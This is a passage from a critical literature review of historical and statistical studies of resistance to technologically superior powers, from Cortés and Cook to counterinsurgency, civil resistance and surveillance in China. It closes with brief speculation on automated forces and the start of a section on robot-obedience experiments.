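Sahagún's Mexica assistants had reason to say that a prophecy had paralysed Moctezuma's court. They were sons and grandsons of the nobles and priests who had failed to foresee the invasion, and the story made that failure easier to explain. The old men they interviewed had mostly been young warriors in 1520 and would not have known what Moctezuma's advisers discussed.

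Many local people do seem to have called the Spaniards *teotl*, which the Spaniards translated as "god". But Townsend argues that the word could also mean a capricious spirit, or a person who impersonated one in a ceremony. People normally described a stranger by his home town or rank, but neither worked for men from outside the known world. After the conquest they switched to their ordinary words for kings and lords. Cortés once sent a lame, scarred, one-eyed musketeer into the forest with some local allies, who announced that they were bringing a *teotl* to kill their enemies. The allies apparently expected a dangerous sorcerer they could use against others.

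Moctezuma acted like a ruler facing a dangerous enemy. He had the coast watched from 1517 and sent painters to record the numbers of men, horses and ships. He offered the Spaniards yearly tribute to turn back and apparently tried at least twice to have them killed. Townsend thinks Moctezuma finally let them into the capital because heavy losses in a battle nearby would have encouraged his subjects to revolt. Once the war began, his warriors made longer spears to use against horsemen. When they captured a cannon they could not fire, they sank it in the lake to keep the Spaniards from recovering it.

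Cortés reported that Moctezuma handed over his kingdom in a speech of welcome. But the Spanish king could lawfully annex only lands that came to him voluntarily or through a just war, so Cortés had good reason to invent a voluntary surrender. A prior surrender also meant the later uprising could be called treason.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A commander writing to a Catholic king might have kept quiet about being worshipped. Townsend also relies partly on the late sources she distrusts to describe how Moctezuma gathered information. Carrasco, a historian of religion, complains that a later book by Townsend says little about the great temple at the centre of Aztec religious life. Moctezuma may well have wondered whether the strangers had sacred powers.

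Townsend argues that the Mexica quickly recognised that the Spaniards had better technology, and their own accounts of the war repeatedly mention iron weapons and armour. In one account Moctezuma urges his people to stop fighting because "we are not their match". If he did say this, he was recommending acquiescence, and he could have done so without believing that the Spaniards were gods.

### Captain Cook and Lono

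The evidence that people took a stranger for a god is stronger for Hawaii. The British navigator James Cook landed at Kealakekua Bay in January 1779, during the Makahiki, a yearly festival for Lono, a god of peace and fertility. He left in early February, but a storm damaged a mast and forced him to return a week later. On 14 February, Hawaiians killed him on the shore after he tried to take their king hostage over a stolen boat.

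The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins argued that Hawaiians received Cook as Lono. Some Danish scholars replied that Hawaiian students at an American mission school had invented the idea in the 1830s. Sahlins (1989), in *Captain Cook at Hawaii*, answered them mainly from the journals of Cook's officers and later visitors:

- A priest wrapped Cook in red cloth, gave him a small pig and recited at length. Lieutenant James King noted that Hawaiians honoured the images of their gods in the same way.
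- On the way to the temple, men carrying wands cried "O Lono" and people threw themselves on the ground. Inside, the priests had Cook stand in a posture that imitated the festival's image of Lono, a long pole with a crosspiece.
- After Cook's death, two priests who secretly brought part of his body to the ship asked when Lono would return and what he would do to them. Hawaiians were still asking a British trader about his return in 1791.

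Sahlins added that American missionaries had no reason to invent a story about a divine Englishman, since it could only help their British rivals in the islands.

The Sri Lankan anthropologist Gananath Obeyesekere attacked this view in *The Apotheosis of Captain Cook* (1992). He argued that Hawaiians gave Cook the name Lono as a chief and made him a god only after his death. He considered the story that they worshipped Cook while he was alive a European myth, of the kind explorers had told about themselves since Columbus and Cortés. He suggested that the king had honoured Cook because he hoped for British help in a war against Maui.

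Obeyesekere (1994) defends two further points in *How to Write a Cook Book*. The first is that one of the main Hawaiian historians of Cook's visit compiled his account more than eighty years later, as a Christian convert. The second is that some of the shouts of "Lono" may have been for a high-ranking priest named Omiah, who also bore that name and was standing near Cook when a crowd shouted it at a boxing match.

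The two men also disagreed about how people think. In *Different cultures, different rationalities?*, Lukes (2012) writes that Sahlins held that different cultures have different rationalities, while Obeyesekere held that all cultures share a practical rationality. Obeyesekere thought practical people would have noticed that Cook was a man. Sahlins replied that this imposed Western common sense on Hawaiians and ignored what they meant by a god.

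Borofsky (1997), in *Cook, Lono, Obeyesekere, and Sahlins*, concludes that Obeyesekere and Sahlins were partly talking at cross-purposes. Obeyesekere mostly tried to cast doubt on the sources and often described his own alternatives as guesses, while Sahlins compared large numbers of documents to see where they agreed. The philosopher Ian Hacking, in *Aloha, aloha*, began with a bias towards Obeyesekere but came to think Sahlins was more likely to be right.

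A third anthropologist, Valerio Valeri (1994), thought the question was partly mistaken. Hawaiians did not divide gods from humans as sharply as Christians do, so a chief who bore Lono's name could share some of the god's qualities. Valeri found no evidence that the king had asked for help against Maui. The temple ceremony combined a rite for Lono with one for Ku, a god linked with war and kingship, and as a whole it matched no known ritual. Valeri suggests the priests improvised it because they feared Cook might turn out to be a conqueror and wanted to hold him to the role of a peaceful god.

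If Valeri is right, treating Cook as a god was partly a way of controlling him. It did not make Hawaiians obey him. Some mocked him towards the end of his stay, and Valeri points out that Polynesians often mocked their gods too. Hawaiians killed Cook within a month of his landing, although his ships carried cannon. The Hawaiian historian Lilikalā Kame‘eleihiwa calls the killing the best part of his visit. The case lends some support to the first half of Uyar's prediction and counts against the second.

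### The movements that outsiders called cargo cults

Under colonial rule, people in Melanesia, the islands north-east of Australia, encountered steamships, tinned food and later aircraft, but did not see the factories that made them. *It's time to abandon the cargo cult metaphor* (2025) argues that the popular picture of islanders building imitation airstrips and waiting for planes to land, which the physicist Richard Feynman made famous, is largely fictional and leaves out decades of colonial oppression.

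By 1979 one scholar had counted 185 movements of this kind. *Cargo cults* (Lindstrom, 2018) describes several. Around Vailala in Papua, in the years after the First World War, people expected their ancestors to arrive on ghostly steamships full of goods. They gave up their old initiation ceremonies, marched and drilled, and sat at tables decorated with flowers in imitation of Australian tea parties. In the 1930s a New Guinea plantation worker named Mambu taught that ancestors inside a volcano were preparing goods for his followers, who would no longer have to pay the colonial head tax. The authorities jailed him for six months, but other leaders continued to spread his message.

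On the island of Tanna, a mysterious figure named John Frum told people in the late 1930s to return to the customs that missionaries had tried to stop, such as drinking kava, a mild drug. He also promised American help. American forces landed in the islands in 1942, which must have seemed to confirm his promise.

Followers commonly believed that their own ancestors had made the goods and that Europeans were intercepting the shipments, so they could be impressed by European wealth and still think that Europeans had no right to it. They did not usually conclude that Europeans were gods.

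Anthropologists disagree about what participants wanted. Some early writers thought they simply wanted the goods. Kenelm Burridge, who studied Mambu's movement, thought they wanted above all to be treated as equals by Australians who treated them like animals or children. Peter Worsley emphasised that the movements united villages that had been hostile to one another. Some leaders also had practical programmes. Paliau Maloat, on the island of Manus, urged communities to pool their gardens and fishing grounds, and won a seat in Papua New Guinea's parliament in 1968.

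Lindstrom gives several reasons why most anthropologists now distrust the label "cargo cult". A colonist who was worried that Christian teaching about equality would unsettle the local people coined it as an insult in a 1945 magazine article. It groups together movements that may have had little in common. It can also make a political movement look foolish, so Lindstrom advises caution about applying it to the campaign against Indonesian rule in West Papua. A few anthropologists still defend the term as useful for comparison.

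### Prophets who promised to remove the newcomers

Some prophets promised that colonists would disappear or that their weapons would stop working. Their followers mostly knew from experience how strong the newcomers were.

#### The Xhosa cattle-killing

The Xhosa of southern Africa had lost a long war against the British by 1853. A lung disease that arrived with European cattle then destroyed many of their herds. In April 1856 a girl of about fifteen named Nongqawuse said that strangers had spoken to her near the Gxarha River. She said they had told her that if people killed their cattle, destroyed their grain and stopped planting, the dead would rise and bring healthy herds and full grain pits. In some versions of the prophecy, the British would also be swept into the sea.

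George Cathcart, the British general who had defeated the Xhosa, was killed by the Russians in the Crimean War. When the Xhosa heard this, some concluded that the Russians were the spirits of dead Xhosa warriors.

The Xhosa king Sarhili supported the prophecy. In *The Dead Will Arise* (1989), the historian Jeff Peires estimates that about 85% of adult men obeyed it and that the Xhosa killed some 400,000 cattle. When the promised dates passed without a miracle, believers blamed the people who had kept their animals, which increased the pressure on everyone else. After the last major disappointment, in February 1857, about 40,000 people starved. The governor, Sir George Grey, used the famine to arrest chiefs, give away Xhosa land and push survivors into working for colonists.

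#### The Ghost Dance

Wovoka, a Paiute man in Nevada, had a vision around the time of a solar eclipse on 1 January 1889. He taught that if Native Americans lived honestly, kept the peace and performed a certain dance, their dead would return to a renewed earth. The dance spread to about thirty peoples. The Lakota took it up after their crops had failed and the United States had broken up their reservation and cut their rations. Some Lakota dancers wore shirts they believed would stop bullets.

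Frightened officials asked for troops, although the dance was not a revolt. Police killed the Lakota leader Sitting Bull while arresting him in December 1890. Two weeks later, at Wounded Knee, soldiers were disarming a group of Lakota when shooting broke out. The soldiers killed at least 150 people and perhaps as many as 300, many of them women and children. Elsewhere, people continued the dance peacefully for years.

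#### The Maji Maji rising

In the south of German East Africa, now Tanzania, the colonial government forced villagers to grow cotton for little pay. In 1904 a healer named Kinjikitile Ngwale began giving out a medicine made with water (*maji* in Swahili) that he said would turn German bullets to water. In July 1905 people in the Matumbi hills pulled up the cotton, starting a revolt that spread across much of the south. The Germans hanged Kinjikitile within weeks, but others continued to distribute the medicine.

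At the end of August several thousand fighters attacked the fort at Mahenge, where a small garrison with two machine guns killed many of them. After a later defeat, some Ngoni fighters reportedly threw away their medicine and shouted that it was a lie. The Germans burned crops and food stores until the revolt collapsed in 1907. An official German estimate put African deaths at 75,000, and later estimates run to 250,000 or more, mostly from hunger. The German side lost 15 Europeans and about 390 African soldiers.

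#### Why people followed these prophets

The anthropologist Anthony Wallace gave such movements a common name in *Revitalization Movements* (1956) and defined them as deliberate, organised efforts by members of a society to build a more satisfying culture. In his account, each person has a mental picture of the world and of how to get by in it. When conquest, disease or hunger makes that picture useless, people try one remedy after another, and many fall into drinking, violence or despair. Then someone, often after a vision, offers a new picture. Followers gather, organise and adapt the message when it meets opposition. If the new picture helps them, it becomes part of ordinary life.

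Wallace's main example was a successful movement led by Handsome Lake, a Seneca prophet in New York State. He had his first vision in 1799 and taught his people to give up alcohol and adopt new ways of farming. His religion still exists. Wallace's theory therefore covers adjustment to a stronger society as well as resistance to it, but it doesn't predict which will happen. Distress alone did not always produce a movement. The Navajo largely rejected the Ghost Dance, and one explanation is that they feared the dead and did not want them back.

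In *Prophets of Rebellion* (1979), the historian Michael Adas asked when movements led by prophets turn violent. He compared Maji Maji with risings in Java, New Zealand, India and Burma. Colonial rule had pushed aside local leaders and left people with much less than they thought they deserved, and petitions and flight no longer worked well. Prophets then gave them a shared cause, and charms against bullets gave them the confidence to fight, but all five risings failed. Because Adas chose only violent movements, his book cannot show how often a prophet's followers stay peaceful.

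Granovetter's thresholds help explain why the charms mattered. Someone who would normally join a revolt only after a thousand others might join after ten if he thinks bullets cannot hurt him. Accepting the medicine in front of others also showed them that he was willing to fight. Peoples who had never acted together could therefore rise within a few weeks. People may revolt despite a hopeless gap in weapons because they can be wrong about the gap. But the mistaken belief gave the rebels no additional leverage, since the weapons used against them were as deadly as before.

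### Predicting reactions to extraterrestrial life

Some researchers have used such encounters to predict how people would react to intelligent beings from another planet. Donald Michael and colleagues at the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, did so as early as 1960, in a report for NASA on the social effects of space exploration. The report devotes only a few paragraphs to extraterrestrial life. In them, Michael and his colleagues note that some societies that were sure of their place in the universe fell apart after meeting unfamiliar ones, while others survived by changing their values and behaviour. They also suggest that a superior civilisation might disturb scientists and engineers most, since its knowledge could make their own work look pointless.

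Michael and his colleagues recommended studying public attitudes and past reactions to strange events, but did not predict a collapse. They named Hadley Cantril's *The Invasion from Mars* (1940) as a useful but limited guide. Cantril studied Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, and estimated that about six million people heard it and at least a million were frightened. Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow argued in 2013 that newspapers had greatly exaggerated the panic. A ratings service telephoned 5,000 households on the night of the broadcast, and only 2% said they were listening to the programme.

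The anthropologist Kathryn Denning argues in *Impossible Predictions of the Unprecedented* (2013) that forecasters who draw on historical encounters tend to rely on a few simplified stories, which they can choose to suit the future they already expect. A pessimist can cite the Aztecs, while an optimist can cite medieval Europe, which gained a great deal from Arabic science. The research on Cortés and Cook strengthens her objection, because historians still disagree about what happened in these cases, which forecasters treat as settled.

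In *How Will We React to the Discovery of Extraterrestrial Life?* (2018), the psychologists Jung Yul Kwon, Michael Varnum and colleagues used software that counts words linked to positive and negative feelings, and to reward and risk. They first applied it to news articles about possible discoveries. They then asked about 500 Americans, recruited online, to describe how they and humanity as a whole would react to news of microbes from another world. Finally, they had about 250 others read a real newspaper article, either a 1996 report of possible fossil microbes in a Martian meteorite, presented as new, or one about scientists creating synthetic life in a laboratory.

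The language was more positive than negative in all three studies, and people wrote more about rewards than about risks. The positive tilt was stronger for the Martian microbes than for the synthetic life. But the participants were all American, and counting words is a crude way to measure feelings. Microbes also cannot give orders, so the results are weak evidence of how people would react to a more powerful intelligence.

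In a small extension of this work presented in 2018, Varnum and his colleagues analysed articles about 'Oumuamua, an object from outside the solar system that a few people thought might be an alien spacecraft. They again found mostly positive language. Those articles at least raised the possibility of superior technology. But most astronomers already thought the object was natural, and it was leaving the solar system, so readers had little reason to be afraid.

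## Statistical studies of resistance to technologically superior powers

Statistical studies cover forgotten conflicts as well as famous ones like those described so far. Some compare people who, by chance or nearly by chance, faced different amounts of force or lived under different rulers.

### How often the weaker side wins wars

In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2001) asked why strong states sometimes lose to much weaker opponents. He measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the stronger side's figure, because large states have commitments elsewhere, and called a war asymmetric if the stronger side still led by at least five to one. In 1965 the United States had about 194 million people and 2.5 million in its armed forces, against 19 million and 256,000 for North Vietnam, so it led by about 50 to 1 after the halving.

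The weaker side won nearly 30% of asymmetric wars between 1800 and 1998. Its share of victories rose with each half-century, from about an eighth before 1850 to about half after 1950.

The political scientist Andrew Mack argued in 1975 that weaker sides win because they care more. A small nation is fighting to survive, while a large one would survive defeat, so its voters or rival elites eventually make it stop fighting. Arreguín-Toft objects that strong states often act as if their survival were at stake. Britain fought two tiny Boer republics in 1899 partly because it thought its empire depended on the sea route past the Cape. Mack's theory also doesn't explain why the results would change over time when the gap in power stays the same.

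Arreguín-Toft's own explanation is the combination of strategies the two sides use. A direct approach targets the other side's armed forces, and an indirect approach targets its will to fight. The weaker side's indirect approach is guerrilla war, and the stronger side's is what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, usually by attacking civilians. If both sides use the same kind of approach, the stronger side should win quickly because nothing offsets its advantage. If the approaches differ, the war should drag on until people in the stronger country lose patience.

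The stronger side won 76% of the wars in which both sides used the same approach, but lost 63% of those in which their approaches differed. A gap this large would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. Wars with differing approaches also lasted longer, an average of 4.86 years compared with 2.69.

The 63% figure is rough. Arreguín-Toft's numbers for each half-century imply that the two sides' approaches differed in only about 22 of 170 wars, and that the weaker side won about 14 of those. With so few wars, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 43% to 80%. Strategy also explains little of the trend. Wars with differing approaches made up 5.9% of wars before 1850 and 22.2% after 1950. If weaker sides win 24% of wars with similar approaches and 63% of wars with differing ones, that change would add only about 6 percentage points to their share of victories.

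The strongest challenge is that nobody assigned these strategies at random. A state that is already losing may switch strategies, and a researcher who knows who won may judge the winner's strategy to be the right response to the loser's. When strategies changed during a war, Arreguín-Toft usually counted the last pair. He counted the Boer War as a matched case because it ended with the British holding Boer civilians in camps while Boer guerrillas fought on. He thinks this rule makes the test harder for his theory because it hides the stronger side's earlier failures. He also grants that many records are missing and that correlation cannot prove causation.

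His measure of power counts people and soldiers, so it cannot tell an army with better machines from one that is simply bigger.

### Mechanized armies and insurgents

Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, studied 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005 and found that states won about 81% of them before the First World War and about 40% afterwards. They attribute the decline mainly to armies' use of motor vehicles. Nineteenth-century armies marched on foot and got much of their food locally, so soldiers met the population every day and got to know them. Mechanized armies bring in their fuel and food and live in separate bases. Their soldiers know less about the people around them, so they have more trouble finding the insurgents and often punish the wrong people.

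Lyall and Wilson measured mechanization mainly by the number of soldiers per motor vehicle. More mechanized armies did significantly worse against insurgents, even allowing for factors such as terrain and the insurgents' outside support. They also compared two American divisions in Iraq in 2003–04, the mechanized 4th Infantry Division and the lighter 101st Airborne, which had a better flow of local information. But the 4th Infantry Division's area included Saddam Hussein's home town, where any American unit would probably have met more hostility.

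Later researchers have disputed the role of the vehicles. In *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion*, MacDonald (2013) rejects explanations based on the design of armies and on stronger or more determined insurgents. He attributes the decline in state victories to the loss of political conditions that had favoured colonial powers in the nineteenth century. Those powers lost many of their local collaborators in the same century that they acquired trucks and tanks, so a comparison across two hundred years can hardly separate the effects of the two changes.

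Comparisons within one war avoid part of this problem. Van Wie and Walden (2022), in *Troops or Tanks?*, studied the Iraqi cities of Ramadi and Basra and concluded that how a unit operated mattered more than how many armoured vehicles it had. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment*, Van Wie explains that the regular rotation of American and British units let him and Walden see what happened when a different type of unit took over. However, the study covers only two cities, and new units may have arrived with new orders as well as new vehicles.

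Mehrl (2023), in *Rage and the Machines?*, studied whether mechanizing an army affects how many civilians each side deliberately kills. He measured mechanization as the number of armoured vehicles per 100 ground soldiers and covered armed conflicts from 1989 to 2016. He followed each pair of government and rebel group over time, so lasting differences such as terrain cannot explain the result. Governments with more armoured vehicles did not kill clearly more or fewer civilians, but the rebels they fought killed more.

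Mehrl argues that mechanized troops know less about whom to target, which should lead them to kill more civilians, but also fight better, which wins civilians over to the government and reduces its need to coerce them. These two effects may roughly cancel out. The rebels, meanwhile, lose voluntary support and turn to violence to get food and prevent informing. However, a result near zero could also mean that neither effect exists. The finding about rebels is a correlation, which a worsening war might produce without mechanization. Still, that finding is a reason not to judge how many people want a rebel group to win by how many help it.

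### Campaigns without weapons

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, compares violent and nonviolent resistance using 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006. Each campaign had at least 1,000 participants and aimed to remove a government, end an occupation or secede. Chenoweth and Stephan counted a campaign as successful if it fully achieved its stated aim within about a year of its peak and had clearly contributed to the result.

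Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. If one treats the campaigns as a random sample, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points for nonviolent campaigns and 6 for violent ones. The advantage of nonviolence was large in campaigns against governments and slight in those against occupation. No nonviolent campaign for secession succeeded.

Chenoweth and Stephan attribute much of the difference to the number of participants. The average nonviolent campaign had about 200,000, four times as many as the average violent one, since people who would never join a guerrilla band may still stay home from work. Soldiers and officials are also more likely to have relatives and neighbours in a larger, more varied campaign, and may then refuse orders.

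The main objection is that the data may favour peaceful campaigns that were already likely to succeed. People may keep a campaign peaceful because they expect the government to give way, and a peaceful protest that the police stop at 200 people never reaches the 1,000 participants needed for inclusion. Campaigns labelled nonviolent also often included stone-throwing and arson. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley found in *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (2018) that riots were also associated with political liberalisation in non-democratic countries.

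In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that about 65% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded in the 1990s, but fewer than 34% did after 2010. Only about 8% of violent campaigns succeeded after 2010.

Part of the reason may be that campaigns have become smaller. The average nonviolent campaign in the 1990s involved 2.7% of the population at its peak, compared with 1.3% after 2010. Chenoweth thinks organisers rely too much on street marches, which are quick to arrange online, and too little on strikes and other noncooperation that takes longer to prepare. Governments have also learned from one another how to divide movements, and use the same digital tools to watch them. The data cannot show how much each factor contributed, and some recent campaigns may yet succeed.

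The fall is relevant to Piven's theory of interdependent power, in which people have leverage over a government when they can withhold something it needs. A strike does this, whereas a march shows the government how many people are angry. If Chenoweth is right that protesters have shifted towards marches, they have been using less of the leverage they still have.

### Bombing and a rounding rule in Vietnam

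Comparisons between whole wars or campaigns always leave some doubt about what caused what. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2018), by Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin, reduces that doubt in studying whether American bombing in South Vietnam weakened or helped the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents.

The Americans mostly bombed hamlets where the Viet Cong were already strong, so a simple comparison of bombed and unbombed hamlets would be misleading. But from 1969 their planners relied on a computerised scoring system. American advisers answered 169 questions about each hamlet, and a computer combined the answers into a security score between 1 and 5. It then rounded the score to the nearest whole number and showed planners only the corresponding letter, from E for the least secure hamlets to A for the most secure.

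Suppose two hamlets score 3.49 and 3.51. They are almost equally secure, but the first rounds down to 3 and the second rounds up to 4, so the first looks a whole grade less secure and is more likely to be bombed. The advisers did not know how the computer weighted their answers, so they could hardly have pushed a favoured hamlet over the line. Any later difference between hamlets just below and just above a cut-off should therefore come from the grade, mainly through the extra bombing it caused. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

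Bombing strengthened the insurgents. The average level of bombing raised the chance that a hamlet had a Viet Cong guerrilla squad by a statistically significant 27 percentage points or so compared with no bombing, in a sample where 38% of hamlets had one. Bombing also weakened local government and reduced participation in non-communist organisations. The resulting loss of security lowered a hamlet's next score, which made further bombing more likely.

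Dell and Querubin also compared villages on either side of a boundary between two military regions. On one side, the US Army relied on heavy firepower. On the other, the Marines put more effort into protecting villages and providing services. Insurgents attacked more on the Army's side, and people there thought worse of the Americans and the South Vietnamese government. This comparison is weaker than the first because the Army and the Marines differed in many ways.

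The rounding design provides better evidence of the effects of bombing than of the reasons for them. Villagers may have joined the Viet Cong out of anger, or because the bombs had driven away the officials who kept the Viet Cong out. The design also applies only to hamlets near a cut-off, which were neither the safest nor the most dangerous in either grade.

Evidence from the war in Chechnya points the other way. *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (Jason Lyall, 2009) compared Chechen villages that Russian artillery shelled more or less at random between 2000 and 2005 with similar villages that it did not shell. Insurgent attacks fell by 24% in the shelled villages relative to the others. The study covered roughly the three months after each shelling, which may be too short for a new generation of recruits to appear. The villagers may also have acquiesced out of fear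 of another shelling.

### German and Vichy rule in France

Jeremy Ferwerda and Nicholas Miller asked in *Political Devolution and Resistance to Foreign Rule* (2014) whether an occupier meets less resistance if it lets local people govern. After defeating France in 1940, Germany ruled the north and west directly and left the rest to a French government based in Vichy. The roughly 1,200-kilometre line between the zones cut through many districts. German troops moved into the southern zone in November 1942, but Vichy officials kept more authority there than in the north.

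Ferwerda and Miller argued that the exact course of the line between Vichy and German-occupied France was locally arbitrary, so towns a few kilometres apart differed mainly in who governed them. They compared these towns using a regression discontinuity design and found significantly less sabotage and other violent resistance on the Vichy side late in the war. They think Vichy kept some groups from resisting by giving them a share of power. Resistance was stronger where the dominant political groups, particularly on the left, had no place in the regime.

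This fits Robinson's theory, in which foreign rulers depend on collaborators who can get local people to obey. But it differs slightly from Hechter's theory, because Vichy's supporters may have cared more about holding office than about how well the government treated everyone else.

Matthew Kocher and Nuno Monteiro criticised the design in *Lines of Demarcation* (2016). They argued from historical records that German planners had placed the line to keep important railways on their own side. Railways were among the resistance's favourite targets, especially when the Allies wanted to stop German troops from reaching Normandy in 1944. A town on the German side might have seen more sabotage because it had a more important track to blow up. In that case the study would have measured opportunities to resist rather than willingness, which might have been equal on both sides.

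Ferwerda and Miller replied that their result held when they accounted for railways. Kocher and Monteiro's objection still makes the result much less convincing. The study depends on the line being arbitrary, and a military planner's reasons for moving it a few kilometres could easily matter in ways a railway map does not capture. The finding that people excluded from power resisted more is also plausible without the line, but the evidence for it is then an ordinary correlation.

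### Attacks on machines

Some people have attacked a technology and left its owners alone. The best-known were the Luddites, English textile workers who broke knitting frames and other machinery from 1811. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the government sent thousands of soldiers to the affected counties.

Farm workers began a larger wave of attacks in Kent in August 1830. They smashed threshing machines, burned haystacks and sent threatening letters signed by an invented leader, "Captain Swing". By 1832 there had been about 3,000 incidents. Threshing, which separates grain from straw, had given labourers paid work through the winter, and a machine could do it with far fewer people.

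Historians have also blamed bad harvests, stingy poor relief and the enclosure of common land. Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth tested the role of the machines in a 2020 article also called *Rage against the Machines*. Nobody had counted threshing machines at the time, so Caprettini and Voth searched local newspapers for farm advertisements that mentioned them. Riots broke out in about 26% of parishes with an advertised machine and about 14% of the others.

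Parishes with threshing machines might have had more riots because farmers bought machines where they already had trouble with their workers. To account for this, Caprettini and Voth used soil type to predict which parishes had machines. Heavy soils suit wheat, and early threshing machines worked much better on wheat than on other grains, so parishes with heavy soil were more likely to have machines for reasons that predate any dispute between farmers and workers. Parishes that had more machines because of their soil also had significantly more riots. There was less rioting where labourers could find other work, and the machines' effect was larger where enclosure had made labourers poorer.

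The soil method works only if soil affected riots solely through the machines. Wheat parishes may also have had lower wages, longer winter unemployment or larger farms, any of which could have angered people even without the machines. Caprettini and Voth controlled for several such differences but could not measure all of them. Newspaper advertisements also miss machines that nobody was trying to sell or let.

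The rioters won higher wages from many farmers, at least for a time. Some Norfolk magistrates advised farmers to stop using threshing machines, and the Home Secretary rebuked them for it. In *Captain Swing* (1969), the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé argued that the machines did not return on the old scale, and judged the rising more effective than any other machine-breaking movement of the century. But the courts tried nearly 2,000 people, hanged 19 and transported about 500 to Australia.

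The riots may also have helped bring about the electoral reform of 1832. In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that places closer to the unrest were more likely to elect supporters of reform in 1831. This supports Acemoglu and Robinson's idea that elites extend the vote because they fear revolt. However, the new voters were mostly middle class, and most farm labourers did not get the vote until 1884. In 1834 the reformed Parliament made poor relief harsher.

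The labourers had lost the leverage that came from their winter work, but they could still threaten property. Nobody could guard a threshing machine in a barn all night, and many farmers probably found it cheaper to give the machine up. People who have no labour left to withhold may still have leverage if they can reach property and damage it.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

*AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, examines whether protests in China lead local governments to buy facial recognition, and whether the purchases reduce later protest. The study combines almost three million government contracts with more than 9,000 reports of unrest, mostly from 2014 to 2020.

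Local governments bought significantly more facial recognition in the months after unrest. Because a government might buy cameras in anticipation of the same trouble that leads to protests, the study used weather to isolate the effect of the protests themselves. Heavy rain makes people less likely to demonstrate but has no obvious connection to police budgets. Protests that happened because of good weather were also followed by more purchases.

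To test the effect of the cameras, Beraja and his colleagues again compared places with similar weather. On days when the weather favored protest, protests rose less in places that had bought more facial recognition. Companies that won these contracts then produced about 49% more software over the next two years, including products for private customers. Purchases prompted by unrest thus helped fund better tools, some of which might make later protests harder.

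The reports of unrest came from an automated database of news stories. A local government that buys cameras may also become better at keeping protests out of the news, so a drop in reported unrest could reflect censorship. Police forces also bought other equipment and may have changed how they worked at the same time, so the cameras may explain only part of any drop. The data also cannot distinguish people who stopped protesting out of fear from people who approve of the cameras.

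Xu Xu argued in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) that a dictator who cannot tell opponents from supporters has to keep everyone fairly content, for instance by paying for public services. In Xu's account, digital surveillance lets the dictator arrest opponents and spend less on everyone else. Xu found that digital surveillance in Chinese counties was associated with more arrests of political activists, higher security spending and lower spending on public goods. This is some of the most direct evidence that technology can remove the public's leverage over rulers, though the government studied still needed taxpayers and police.

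### What an automated force might change

All the rulers in these studies needed some cooperation from local people, and nearly all could lose their own soldiers. An automated force might have neither weakness. The table gives a judgement of how far each finding depends on these two weaknesses.

| Finding | Depends on the stronger side needing local cooperation | Depends on it caring about its own casualties |
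|---|---|---|
| Guerrillas often outlast armies that fight them directly | Partly, because armies need help to find them | Largely, because long wars cost lives, though they also cost money |
| Mechanized armies win less often | Largely, because they lack local information | Partly, because fear of losses keeps troops in vehicles and bases |
| Large nonviolent campaigns often succeed | Almost entirely | Hardly at all |
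| Bombing strengthened the Viet Cong | Hardly at all as a reaction, but more for its effect on the war | Hardly at all |
| The Vichy zone saw less resistance | Largely, because local officials had to deliver obedience | Hardly at all |
| Machine-breaking delayed threshing machines | Partly, because farmers still needed labourers at harvest | Hardly at all, since the damage was to property |
| Facial recognition reduced protest | Partly, because police still had to act on what the cameras showed | Hardly at all |

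Chenoweth and Stephan's results would apply least to a power that relies on machines, because machines, unlike soldiers, have no family ties to the protesters, and their owners do not need the protesters' labor. A campaign could still win over the people who control the machines, if they care what others think of them.

The role of casualties is harder to judge. If strong states lost mainly because their publics could not bear the deaths, democracies should lose to insurgents more often than dictatorships do. Most earlier studies had looked only at democracies, but *Do Democracies Make Inferior Counterinsurgents?* (Lyall 2010) compared the two and found no significant difference in how often they won or how long their wars lasted. This result suggests that replacing soldiers with machines might help a ruler less than Mack's theory implies. But dictators also worry about losing soldiers, so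 the comparison cannot show what happens when a ruler has none to lose.

Guerrillas also depend on their enemy's restraint, because they leave their farms and families within the enemy's reach. Arreguín-Toft writes that when the Boer commanders debated surrender in March 1900, their faith in British decency tipped a close decision towards fighting on. The British then put Boer families in camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died. Arreguín-Toft notes that states sometimes use such methods to spare their own soldiers, but risk opposition at home and intervention from abroad. An automated force would remove that motive, but it would also remove the soldiers who might refuse to take part or tell others what they had seen.

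Armed drones are the closest existing example of a force that its targets cannot hurt, since the pilots sit far from the people they attack. Patrick Johnston and Anoop Sarbahi found in *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan* (2016) that militant attacks became less frequent and less deadly after strikes. Rafat Mahmood and Michael Jetter found in *Gone with the Wind* (2023) that terrorism instead increased in the weeks after strikes, along with hostility towards the United States. Their method better separates the effect of the strikes from the Americans' reasons for ordering them, because it uses changes in the number of strikes caused by strong winds, which ground drones. On this evidence, people may become more willing to resist a force they cannot hurt. But the drones could not govern the region, and they relied partly on local informers to find their targets.

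## Experiments on obeying machines and giving them authority

People gave the orders that American drones carried out over Pakistan, but researchers have also studied what happens when a machine gives the orders, offers advice or makes a government's decisions. Most of these studies are experiments with volunteers who were free to leave.

### Orders from a robot

*Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, 2013) tested whether a robot could keep people at a job they wanted to quit. Volunteers at the University of Manitoba changed the endings of file names from .jpg to .png, one file at a time, for up to 80 minutes. The researchers told them three times that they could leave whenever they liked. For half the volunteers, the experimenter was a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat, and for the other half it was a Nao, a humanoid robot 58 cm tall with a childlike voice.

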